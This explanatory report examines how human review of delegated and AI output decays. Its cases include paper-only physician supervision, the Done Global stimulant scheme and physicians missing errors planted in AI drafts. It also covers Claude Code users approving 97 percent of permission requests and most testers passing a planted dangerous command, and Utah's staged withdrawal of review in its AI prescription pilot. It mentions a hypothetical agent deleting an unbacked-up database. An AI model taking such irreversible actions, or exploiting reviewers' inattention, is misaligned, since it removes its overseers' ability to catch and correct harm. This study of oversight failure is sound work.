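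Even a small fee gives a physician a reason to overlook faults in a nurse's work, because finding too many may mean losing a paying client. Georgia generally bars physicians from working as employees of the nurses they supervise. Mississippi is less strict about payment. In *Billing for Collaborative Oversight*, the Mississippi State Board of Medical Licensure only tells physicians who charge for their time to negotiate rates "considering fair market value".

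Martin and Alexander found no significant difference by career stage in nurses' likelihood of paying a fee, after adjusting for other factors. If the fees paid for close supervision of beginners, nurses early in their careers should have been more likely to pay them. Nurses in rural areas had about 50 percent higher odds of a fee than those in cities, and nurses whose physician worked elsewhere were also more likely to face one. About a third of nurses with an agreement said its terms significantly restricted their care of patients.

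Both researchers worked for the NCSBN, which designed the survey, and they didn't ask physicians for their views. The later evidence isn't very independent of this survey. *How collaborative practice agreements impede the provision of vital behavioral health services* (Martin, Chapman and Phoenix, 2020) combined 94 interviews on psychiatric nursing with 699 responses from what was probably the same national survey. *Evaluating the Impact of Executive Orders Lifting* (2023) cites the 2019 survey when it describes agreements, distance limits and chart reviews as unnecessary barriers. The survey can show that nurses find these rules burdensome, but it didn't measure patient outcomes.

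### Dangerous, or never needed?

If many supervising physicians barely supervise, patients may be at risk without knowing it, or the supervision may have been unnecessary all along.

A few studies of patients support the second view. Grimes and colleagues (2018), as summarized in Campaign for Action's *Recent Studies Demonstrate Important* (2019), found no difference in the control of diabetes and high blood pressure between community health centers in the most and least restrictive states. Another 2018 study, of diabetes care in the Veterans Health Administration, found that over four years of follow-up, patients of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians had comparable blood sugar levels at diagnosis and at the start of drug treatment.

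The veterans study compares professions, so it provides little evidence on whether supervising a nurse practitioner makes a difference. The comparison between states is more relevant. But if supervision in the restrictive states is mostly nominal, nurses in both groups of states are working largely on their own, and we would expect similar results even if real supervision were valuable. The state comparison suggests that the legal requirement does little for these patients, but it can't show what a physician who read the charts would have added.

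Diabetes and high blood pressure are common conditions with numerical targets, and people can learn to treat them well from experience and a good protocol. A supervisor might matter more for an unusual diagnosis or a dangerous drug. *Medical Malpractice Newsletter* (2013), from the Tennessee law firm Rainey Kizer, describes a patient who died of intoxication from Demerol, an opioid painkiller that a physician assistant had prescribed. During the lawsuit, the state censured the supervising physician for not reviewing physician assistants' prescriptions for controlled drugs within the ten days its rules allowed. A review on the tenth day might have come too late for this patient, but regular reviews could have shown whether the assistant was prescribing such drugs carelessly.

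People who favor supervision can reasonably argue that a supervisor who exists only on paper is worse than none. A patient or pharmacist who sees a physician's name on a prescription form may assume that the physician is checking, and so check less carefully themselves. A nurse who officially practices alone at least knows that nobody will catch a mistake later.

Martin and Alexander, by contrast, want states to let these nurses practice independently. Yet they call regular communication and record reviews potentially important checks on nurses early in their careers, and complain that the agreements do little to provide them. Their argument supports replacing a weak requirement for everyone with a serious one for beginners, which would be harder to satisfy with a signature. On balance, the evidence suggests that experienced nurses treating common conditions never needed routine physician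 review. There is much less evidence on controlled drugs, for which Georgia, Missouri and Tennessee require the most review.

### Done Global

Done Global, a California company, offered ADHD treatment online for a monthly fee. *ADHD Undone* (Newsome, 2026) describes the company's aim as making treatment as easy as ordering takeout. On July 7, 2026, a federal court sentenced Done's founder and former chief executive, Ruthia He, to six years in prison and its former clinical president, David Brody, to two. The court also fined each of them $1 million.

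The IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026) gives prosecutors' account of the scheme at Done. The company spent more than $40 million on social media advertising. It capped first appointments at half the usual length and pressed clinicians to prescribe stimulants even to patients they didn't believe had ADHD. It fired or refused to hire clinicians who wouldn't comply. Prosecutors said the scheme unlawfully distributed more than 37 million pills.

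After the first appointment, Done's "auto-refill" feature kept follow-up visits to a minimum. The software generated a message that the patient wanted more Adderall, and a prescriber signed. Federal law doesn't allow refills of Schedule II drugs, so each new supply needed a new prescription, which gave the prescriber a chance to stop treatment. But Done paid up to $60,000 a month to clinicians who signed a prescription every 30 seconds. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Prescribers kept signing prescriptions for patients whom hospitals were holding involuntarily for psychiatric care, and for some who had died.

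Brody himself prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 people, about 60 each, without evaluating any of them or opening any of their records. He admitted to spending 30 seconds per refill. At that rate, signing one prescription for each patient would have taken him about 55 hours.

The prescriber's review failed as a check because Done had reduced it to a formality. A clinic physician who slowly stops reading renewals may not realize how little checking is left, but Done's managers designed the process to be fast and paid for that speed. Even a simple refill protocol would have been stricter. A nurse who must find a recent blood pressure reading has to open the chart, while Done's message established only that the patient wanted the drug, which is weak evidence of need, especially when the drug is addictive.

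Many people inside and outside Done noticed the problem. Clinical leaders repeatedly warned of "legal consequences", and Ruthia He answered employees who raised concerns by offering an expensive car to the first person arrested. When one prescriber questioned whether the practice was legal, Brody told her to prescribe stimulants anyway and not to worry about jail. Relatives wrote to say that patients had bipolar disorder or had become psychotic on Adderall. Three mothers testified at the trial that they had tried to get Done to stop prescribing to their children and been ignored.

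The relatives knew enough to find fault with the prescriptions but couldn't stop them. Prescribers could refuse to sign, at the risk of their jobs, but Done didn't let its independent practitioners discharge patients. Pharmacies were better placed to stop a prescription because they could refuse to supply the drug and didn't work for Done. According to *Done Global*, an encyclopedia entry on the company, Walmart and CVS had stopped filling its prescriptions for controlled drugs by May 2022.

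That refusal made a difference but didn't end the scheme. The defendants falsely told pharmacies that Done had strong compliance measures, and Ruthia He set up a second company, Mindful Mental Wellness, to get around the blocks. Insurers also checked some prescriptions by requiring approval in advance. Done got that approval by falsely stating that it used urine drug screens and had already tried other medicines, and insurers paid about $12.3 million.

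After a grand jury subpoena, Ruthia He moved staff to encrypted messaging and had documents deleted. Fierce Healthcare's *Founder of telehealth startup Done sentenced to six years in prison* reported that a San Francisco jury convicted both defendants in November 2025 of illegally distributing controlled drugs and conspiring to do so. The jury also convicted both of conspiring to commit health care fraud, and Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice.

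A chart review quota would probably not have prevented this, because the obvious person to organize the review inside Done was its clinical president, who was signing prescriptions without opening the records. Anyone who did honestly read a tenth of the company's charts would soon have found patients whom nobody had examined for years.

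## Why reviewers stop reviewing, and how many errors they then miss

Done's managers paid prescribers to sign without reading. Most organizations never need to pay for this, because even a conscientious reviewer has good reason to check less when the adviser is nearly always right. Economists worked out this logic for bosses and subordinates in the 1990s. More recently, researchers have planted mistakes in AI output and counted how many the reviewers missed.

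### When it makes sense to check less

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who investigates and makes a proposal. Here the agent is called the "adviser", to avoid confusion with the AI agents discussed below. In the renewal example, the physician is the principal and the clinic's software is the adviser. Each case offers several options that look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad that nobody would pick one at random.

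The model needs five symbols:

- E is the probability that the principal learns the facts of the case. She can raise it by putting in more effort.
- e is the probability that the adviser learns the facts.
- B is what the principal gains if the best option for her goes ahead.
- α (alpha) measures how far the two sides' interests agree, from just above 0 up to 1. If the adviser's favorite option goes ahead, the principal gains αB on average, so when α is 1 she loses nothing by accepting it.
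- g(E) is the cost of the principal's effort, which climbs more and more steeply as she gets closer to certainty.

A principal who knows the facts picks her own favorite and gains B. If only the adviser knows them, she does best to approve the proposal, because αB is better than nothing and a blind choice of her own could be much worse. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected gain, after subtracting the cost of effort, is

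EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Extra effort is worth less to her when the adviser is good. Learning the facts of a case is worth B, but she would have gained αeB on average by approving whatever the adviser proposed. She stops where the cost of a little more effort, written g′(E), equals the difference:

g′(E) = B(1 − αe)

The adviser has real authority when the adviser knows the facts and the principal doesn't. The probability of that is (1 − E)e.

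For example, let the disutility of effort be g(E) = BE²/2. Its slope is BE, so the condition becomes E = 1 − αe. Suppose the two sides mostly agree (α = 0.9) and the adviser gets much better.

| | Adviser knows the facts half the time (e = 0.5) | Adviser knows them 95% of the time (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal learns the facts (E) | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Adviser has real authority, (1 − E)e | 0.23 | 0.81 |
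| Nobody knows and nothing happens | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Principal's gain after the cost of effort | 0.60B | 0.87B |

The principal has cut her checking by almost three-quarters, and she is better off. She checks less because checking is now less likely to change the outcome, not because she has become lazy or been fooled.

But more bad proposals are now approved. In Aghion and Tirole's simplest case, only two options are worth considering, and α is the chance that both sides prefer the same one. The principal then approves an option she would have rejected if she had known the facts with probability (1 − E)e(1 − α). This is about 2 percent of cases with the weaker adviser and 8 percent with the better one. The increase comes from far more proposals going through unread, since the share that suit her hasn't changed.

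A principal with many cases to check, like the clinic physician with forty renewals at the end of the day, spends less effort on each. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to one boss with several subordinates, where the cost depends on her total effort. With the cost formula above, a principal who would learn the facts 15 percent of the time with one good adviser would learn them about 1.5 percent of the time with ten. A different formula would give different numbers but the same direction.

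Aghion and Tirole concluded that a firm should overload its bosses somewhat, by giving them more people to supervise than would otherwise be profitable. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, so a boss too busy to interfere gets more initiative from her staff. Renewal software presumably doesn't look harder for drug interactions when the physician stops reading, so a clinic loses control without getting this benefit.

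The model also leaves out mistakes by the adviser, which matter for AI advice. In the model, an adviser who hasn't learned the facts admits it, because a blind guess could turn out badly for the adviser too. Approving advice unread can therefore go wrong only because the adviser and the principal want different things. But the software that didn't account for the woman's spironolactone displayed the same suggestion it would have displayed if it had. We could extend α to cover mistakes as well as conflicts of interest, but then the principal would need to know how often the adviser is wrong.

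The model assumes the physician knows how reliable the software is. A real physician has to estimate this from the cases she has checked, so the less she checks, the less likely she is to notice that an update has made the software worse. The model also assumes she chooses her effort deliberately, which leaves out tiredness and habit. Finally, B is the physician's own gain, but the patient bears most of the harm from a bad renewal, so a level of checking that suits the physician may be too low for the patient.

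### How a whole clinic stops reading

Everyone in a department can come to ignore the same written rule, which one physician's choice of effort doesn't explain. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's influential explanation comes from her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and each safe return made the damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this normalization of deviance, meaning that people come to regard an unsafe practice as normal because it doesn't cause a disaster right away. Warning signs may build up for years while people misread or overlook them.

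In 1994, American fighter jets shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, an article in the workplace safety magazine ISHN, reports that 26 people died. Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, attributed the accident to practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He found the accident disturbing because the people involved had behaved much as one would expect.

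The two ideas overlap, but in Vaughan's account people see the warning signs and explain them away. Practical drift can happen without any warning sign, as each group adapts the rules to its own work while assuming that other groups follow them as written.

A clinic could easily stop checking charts before renewing prescriptions and fail to notice the harm. One physician finds that the renewal queue takes five minutes without opening the charts, a colleague hears this and speeds up, and a new physician learns that five minutes is normal. The pharmacist has read only the policy and assumes that somebody opened the chart. Most patients who take lisinopril with spironolactone will be fine, so the clinic gets little sign that anything is wrong. When a patient has high potassium, the physicians may attribute it to her kidneys rather than the drugs.

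Both accounts began with a disaster, and investigators seldom write books about organizations that departed from their procedures and did well. In the dispute over emergency nurses' protocols, the written rule eventually changed, not the practice. We therefore can't tell from a gap between practice and procedure which of the two is worse without measuring what the reviewers miss.

### Wrong drafts in the physician's inbox

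Many health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages to their doctors. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area to review 18 such drafts and edit them before sending. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave information about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

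PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that the 20 physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35 and 45 percent sent a given faulty draft unchanged. The rest of those who missed an error edited the draft but left the mistake in, so edits don't prove that a physician noticed the error.

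Afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use. A hospital that relied on a staff survey would have concluded that the system worked well. Biro and colleagues suspected that the 14 sound drafts contributed to the missed errors, because people watch a reliable machine less closely. If so, physicians might read even less carefully in a real inbox with fewer errors. But a physician who knows the patient may notice errors that a volunteer in a simulation would miss.

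The simulation also had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their replies from scratch. Some physicians might have given outdated vaccine advice even without the draft, so we can't attribute every miss to it. That explanation is less plausible for the ketoacidosis case, where the child had textbook signs but only five of the 20 physicians flagged the omission.

In real use, clinicians often ignore such drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system used 19.4 percent of the drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Usage rose from 12 to 20 percent after the health system refined its instructions to the AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that decades of research on automation have found people relying on machines too much in some settings and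 rejecting them after seeing a mistake in others. Low usage doesn't show that clinicians carefully read the drafts they did use, though. They may have ignored drafts because of their tone or length and still missed errors in the ones they sent.

### Wrong diagnoses

A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training helps. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

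Physicians given the unchanged advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given advice with errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The advice contained errors in only three of the second group's six cases. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the errors lowered scores on the faulty cases by about 28 points.

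These physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and they had recently spent 20 hours learning about its faults. Every participant had taken this training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Experience seems to give reviewers some protection against missing errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

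| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. A department that looked only at those cases would not learn that its senior radiologists were more than twice as likely as its beginners to read a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion. Even the senior radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

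One popular remedy is to have the AI show its evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that finds and cites medical sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent across 736 decisions.

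In the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer 31 times, or 65 percent of the time. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves. A physician who is sure of her answer is probably more likely to decide that CORA's source doesn't support the opposite one, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. But other work supports the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a study by Jabbour and colleagues, which found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations didn't remove the effect. Park observes that language models give a plausible rationale with each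 action they propose, whereas older tools offered a prediction. A busy reviewer can easily mistake the rationale for a sign that someone has already checked the action.

The CORA results also show why it is hard to persuade people to review more. Physicians turned down bad advice that would have misled them 31 times, but they also did not take good advice that would have corrected them 61 times. By Chanda and colleagues' figures, CORA was right on about 87 percent of the 192 questions that three physicians rated. The physicians might well have scored higher by accepting all of CORA's advice. A reviewer can improve on an adviser this accurate only by telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and looking harder at each answer doesn't guarantee that.

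### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Coding agents provide much more data on approval than clinics do, because the software can record every click. Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer and, in its original setting, asked for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and warned of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent.

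Another version of Aghion and Tirole's model fits these users well. In it, the only drawback of checking is delay, and a principal who trusts the adviser enough approves at once without looking. When a developer is waiting for the agent to continue, every minute of checking holds up the work. A short delay doesn't matter for a 90-day renewal that could wait until morning, so a physician who hurries through one must be doing so because her queue is long.

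Users were much less likely to approve Claude Code's plans for the work ahead, rejecting 39 percent of them. Some probably just wanted something different, so a rejected plan wasn't necessarily a bad one. Still, people seem to give more thought to one question about the whole job than to the fiftieth question about a single command.

Many users also set up their tools to skip permission requests. According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that approved some commands automatically, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to approve almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. These rules work like standing orders with no real criteria and no approval from anyone else.

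Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how such habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the moment the agent stops.)

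Anthropic's interpretation was that experienced users supervise by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action beforehand. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the adviser goes ahead without approval and the principal may stop the work later. This works when someone can still undo a mistake after noticing it, but not when, for example, the agent has deleted a database that has no backup.

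The higher interruption rate is weak evidence that users were catching errors. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. A user who approves every action can also stop the agent by refusing one, so has less need to interrupt. Even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run without interrupting, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

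The users who reach 750 sessions also aren't typical of those who start. People who dislike handing over control may stop using the product earlier, which would raise the automatic approval rate among the remaining users even if no one changed their habits.

People supervised agents less on harder tasks. When agents built by Anthropic's customers worked on the simplest tasks, 87 percent of their actions had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on the most complex tasks. Anthropic suggested that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This behavior is closer to that of Aghion and Tirole's adviser, who admits ignorance, but Anthropic cautioned that Claude may not be stopping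 at the right moments.

People can also be right to intervene less if the agent's work has improved and needs less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### One dangerous command per session

None of these figures measures how many dangerous actions people would catch. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

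Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the dangerous command. Testers who met it early in a session refused about 17 percent of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more requests refused about 5 percent of the time.

With so many testers, chance can't explain a result this low, but the setting might. The code wasn't theirs, and they had little to lose if something went wrong. A developer with a year's work on the machine would probably read more carefully. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. The fall during the session is harder to interpret because each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and testers who approve everything quickly will reach their fiftieth request sooner.

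Anthropic used these data to justify replacing most permission requests in Claude Code with an automated check. The check would be the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from August 14. In the company's test, it stopped 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

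Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells an agent that is more useful when it can work for hours without stopping, but the 13.6 percent figure is in line with what independent researchers found among physicians. The people in the comparison were clicking through a long series of requests, so the result doesn't show how a developer would do with three requests a day, each about something important. Anthropic wrote in its earlier post that the automated check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in the August post it still advises users to review changes to such systems themselves. Given the test results, that advice will help only if users review those changes very differently from the way the testers did.

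### What an approval rate can't show

Suppose that a coding agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses nine of the dangerous requests and 21 harmless ones that looked suspicious. A careless reviewer refuses one of the dangerous requests and 29 harmless ones for no good reason. Both approve 97 percent of the requests, but the careful reviewer lets one dangerous action through and the careless reviewer lets through nine.

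A perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of these requests, and someone who never looked at them would approve 100 percent. When errors are rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how reviewers treat harmless requests, so a very high rate doesn't show whether they are really reviewing. The ventilator staff at LDS Hospital had a very high approval rate and did review. The same limitation applies to the concordance rate in Utah's AI prescription pilots and to the records of insurance company physicians who signed denials in bulk, which later sections discuss.

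Counting refusals isn't enough to tell whether a reviewer is examining proposals. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a boss who rubber-stamps a proposal from one who knows its faults but lets it pass because the matter is minor, and both leave the same log of clicks. The time spent on a review helps identify extreme cases, such as Done's 30-second prescriptions, since nobody can examine a patient's record properly in that time. But a longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer read the chart, which may have been open for five minutes while they answered the telephone.

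Measuring how many errors reviewers catch requires knowing which outputs were wrong. An expert could recheck a random sample of approved cases, but if one case in 100 is wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about two errors, too few for a reliable estimate. Planting errors solves this problem because the tester knows where they are and can decide how many to include.

A planted error might be a renewal suggestion for an invented patient whose chart lists spironolactone and has no recent potassium test. The software puts it in the physician's queue with the real suggestions, records whether she approves it, and blocks the prescription from reaching a pharmacy. If one suggestion in 100 is planted, a physician who reviews forty a day will see about two planted errors a week, or 30 in 15 weeks. If she caught half of those 30, her true catch rate could still be roughly a third to two-thirds. Ten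 physicians together would see 30 in a week and a half, so the clinic could assess its review process long before it could fairly judge any one physician.

The test also needs cases without errors, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The most useful measure is the difference between how often reviewers accept good output and how often they accept bad output. The experiments so far have mostly measured how often they accept bad output.

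| Reviewers | Wrong output | Share that reviewers caught or resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator staff at LDS Hospital | 300 faulty instructions in routine care | 73% |
| Dermatology physicians who had first answered correctly | 48 wrong answers from CORA | 65% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 12 wrong suggestions in 40 | 46% |
| Primary care physicians | 4 wrong drafts in 18 | About 33% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 12 wrong suggestions in 40 | 20% |
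| Paid testers of a coding agent | 1 dangerous command per session | 14% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the professions by these results. But reviewers in the first two rows could compare the machine's output with their own prediction or answer. The ventilator staff could predict the next instruction, and the dermatology physicians had written down an answer before they saw CORA's. The primary care physicians started from the AI's draft, and the testers had only a command to approve or refuse. A trial could test whether this explains the difference by having some reviewers commit to an answer before they see the advice and others after.

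The result of a test with planted errors depends heavily on which errors the tester chooses. A physician who catches a misspelled drug name might not catch a missed case of ketoacidosis. Reviewers who learn about the planted errors may read more carefully, which is good for patients but means the test no longer measures ordinary behavior. The test also can't reveal a fault that nobody has thought of. Once a clinic thinks of planting a chart with spironolactone, it can add the drug to its renewal criteria the same day instead of relying on a tired physician to notice it.

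## Utah's AI prescription pilots: review withdrawn in stages

Utah has planned how physicians will withdraw from reviewing an AI system's prescription renewals. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians. At first, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Later, physicians review renewals after they have gone out, and eventually they review only a sample. Utah's contract sets the number of patients required before each change, unlike in a clinic where physicians gradually stop reviewing.

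### A standing order for software

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is titled a draft but has signatures dated October 23 and 24, 2025. The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce certain rules for 12 months, as long as Doctronic follows the safety plan attached to the contract. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can grant this kind of relief only with the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry.

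The safety plan serves as a standing order, except that software applies it instead of a nurse. It lists 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions but including a cough and cold mixture. The system may renew a listed drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients have to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, but the plan doesn't specify how many.

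Suppose the woman in the earlier example asks Doctronic to renew her lisinopril. She proves her identity through an outside verification company and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks that the name on the label is hers and reads the drug and dose. It also checks Surescripts, a network that shares prescription records between prescribers and pharmacies. If the network has a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the system asks why she takes the drug, how well it works and what else she takes. It also asks about side effects, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests.

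Both lisinopril and spironolactone are on the list. The system's interaction check should catch the combination if she mentions the new drug or the pharmacy records include it, whereas the clinic physician with forty renewals would miss it. But pharmacy records don't include blood test results, so the system would have to ask her about her potassium level, and she may not know it.

The system must escalate a case to a physician when its complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can send a renewal back to a Doctronic physician, and the company must tell them that the renewal came from an AI system, which gives them less reason to assume that a prescriber examined the case.

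Doctronic's plan refers to "evidence-based clinical guidelines" without identifying them or giving the thresholds at which a result would stop a renewal. Houston Methodist's potassium order includes a specific creatinine level, so a pharmacist can read it and object. An outsider can check Doctronic's drug list line by line, but would have to work out the other criteria from the system's decisions, which the company must log and keep available for review.

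When Doctronic renews a prescription, the physician who first wrote it doesn't get an alert. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell their own doctors, although the renewal does appear in Surescripts. So the heart specialist who started the woman on spironolactone might not know that Doctronic had just renewed her lisinopril.

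### Two hundred and fifty of what?

The signed contract sets the stages of review by number of patients. Doctronic's physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, analyze escalated cases every quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

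Other accounts give different numbers. Medical Economics (2026), the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, and a spokesperson for Utah's Department of Commerce all put the first phase at 250 renewals for each class of drug. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that Doctronic would check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase.

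| Phase | Signed contract | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal for 250 patients, before issue | 250 renewals in each drug class, before issue |
| Two | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, after issue | 10% of cases |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample |

Counting by drug class would greatly increase physician review. The drug list has nine classes, so physicians would review 2,250 renewals before the first phase ended for all of them. This would also produce better evidence, because a mixed group of 250 patients might include only a few on blood thinners, where a mistake can cause serious bleeding. The second change, by contrast, would cut the number of cases physicians examine in phase two by nine-tenths.

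The contract allows the AI office's director to amend the safety plan in writing, but the state appears not to have published an amendment on either point. For phase two, the signed terms are the better guide, because in April 2026 the state described that phase as review soon after each prescription goes out and mentioned random sampling only for phase three. The 10 percent figure may be a change the company expects, or a confusion between phases two and three. For phase one, the state's spokesperson has used the count by drug class, so officials may be applying a stricter rule than the one they signed. Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months, which would fit either the stricter rule or a small number of patients.

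The contract also lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no passing scores. Officials could therefore wait for the results and then set scores that the results meet.

### The named prescriber

A prescription normally carries the name of a licensed prescriber, even if that person had no part in it. Under Schedule A of the contract, the licensing division will not enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic clinician who relied on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

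This is more honest than supervising nurse practitioners only on paper, because nobody reading the contract could think that the named clinician had examined the case. A clinician who only lends a name is safe from the division, but seems to lose that protection by phoning the woman to ask about her potassium, because the call is contact with a patient. It makes sense to hold clinicians to ordinary standards once they start treating someone, but this also gives the named prescriber a reason to avoid contact with patients.

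The protection probably matters little in phase one, because physicians review the renewals that carry their names. By phase three, at least 90 percent of renewals could carry the name of someone who hasn't seen them.

The contract doesn't change federal law, including the device law that the next section discusses, and it doesn't limit a patient's right to sue. It is less clear who would pay damages. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled whether a company in Doctronic's position has the responsibility that a signing doctor normally has. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Yet its terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", according to a May 6 memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026).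 The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* says that renewals are currently free, so for many patients the cap would be $200.

The AI office asked the company to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, later listed updated liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

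### Several agreement rates from one pilot

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a physician. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. The first or second physician agreed with 97 percent of the AI's recommended renewals.

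Out of 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Neither physician agreed with the AI's renewal | 22 |
| AI escalated and the physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated and the physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

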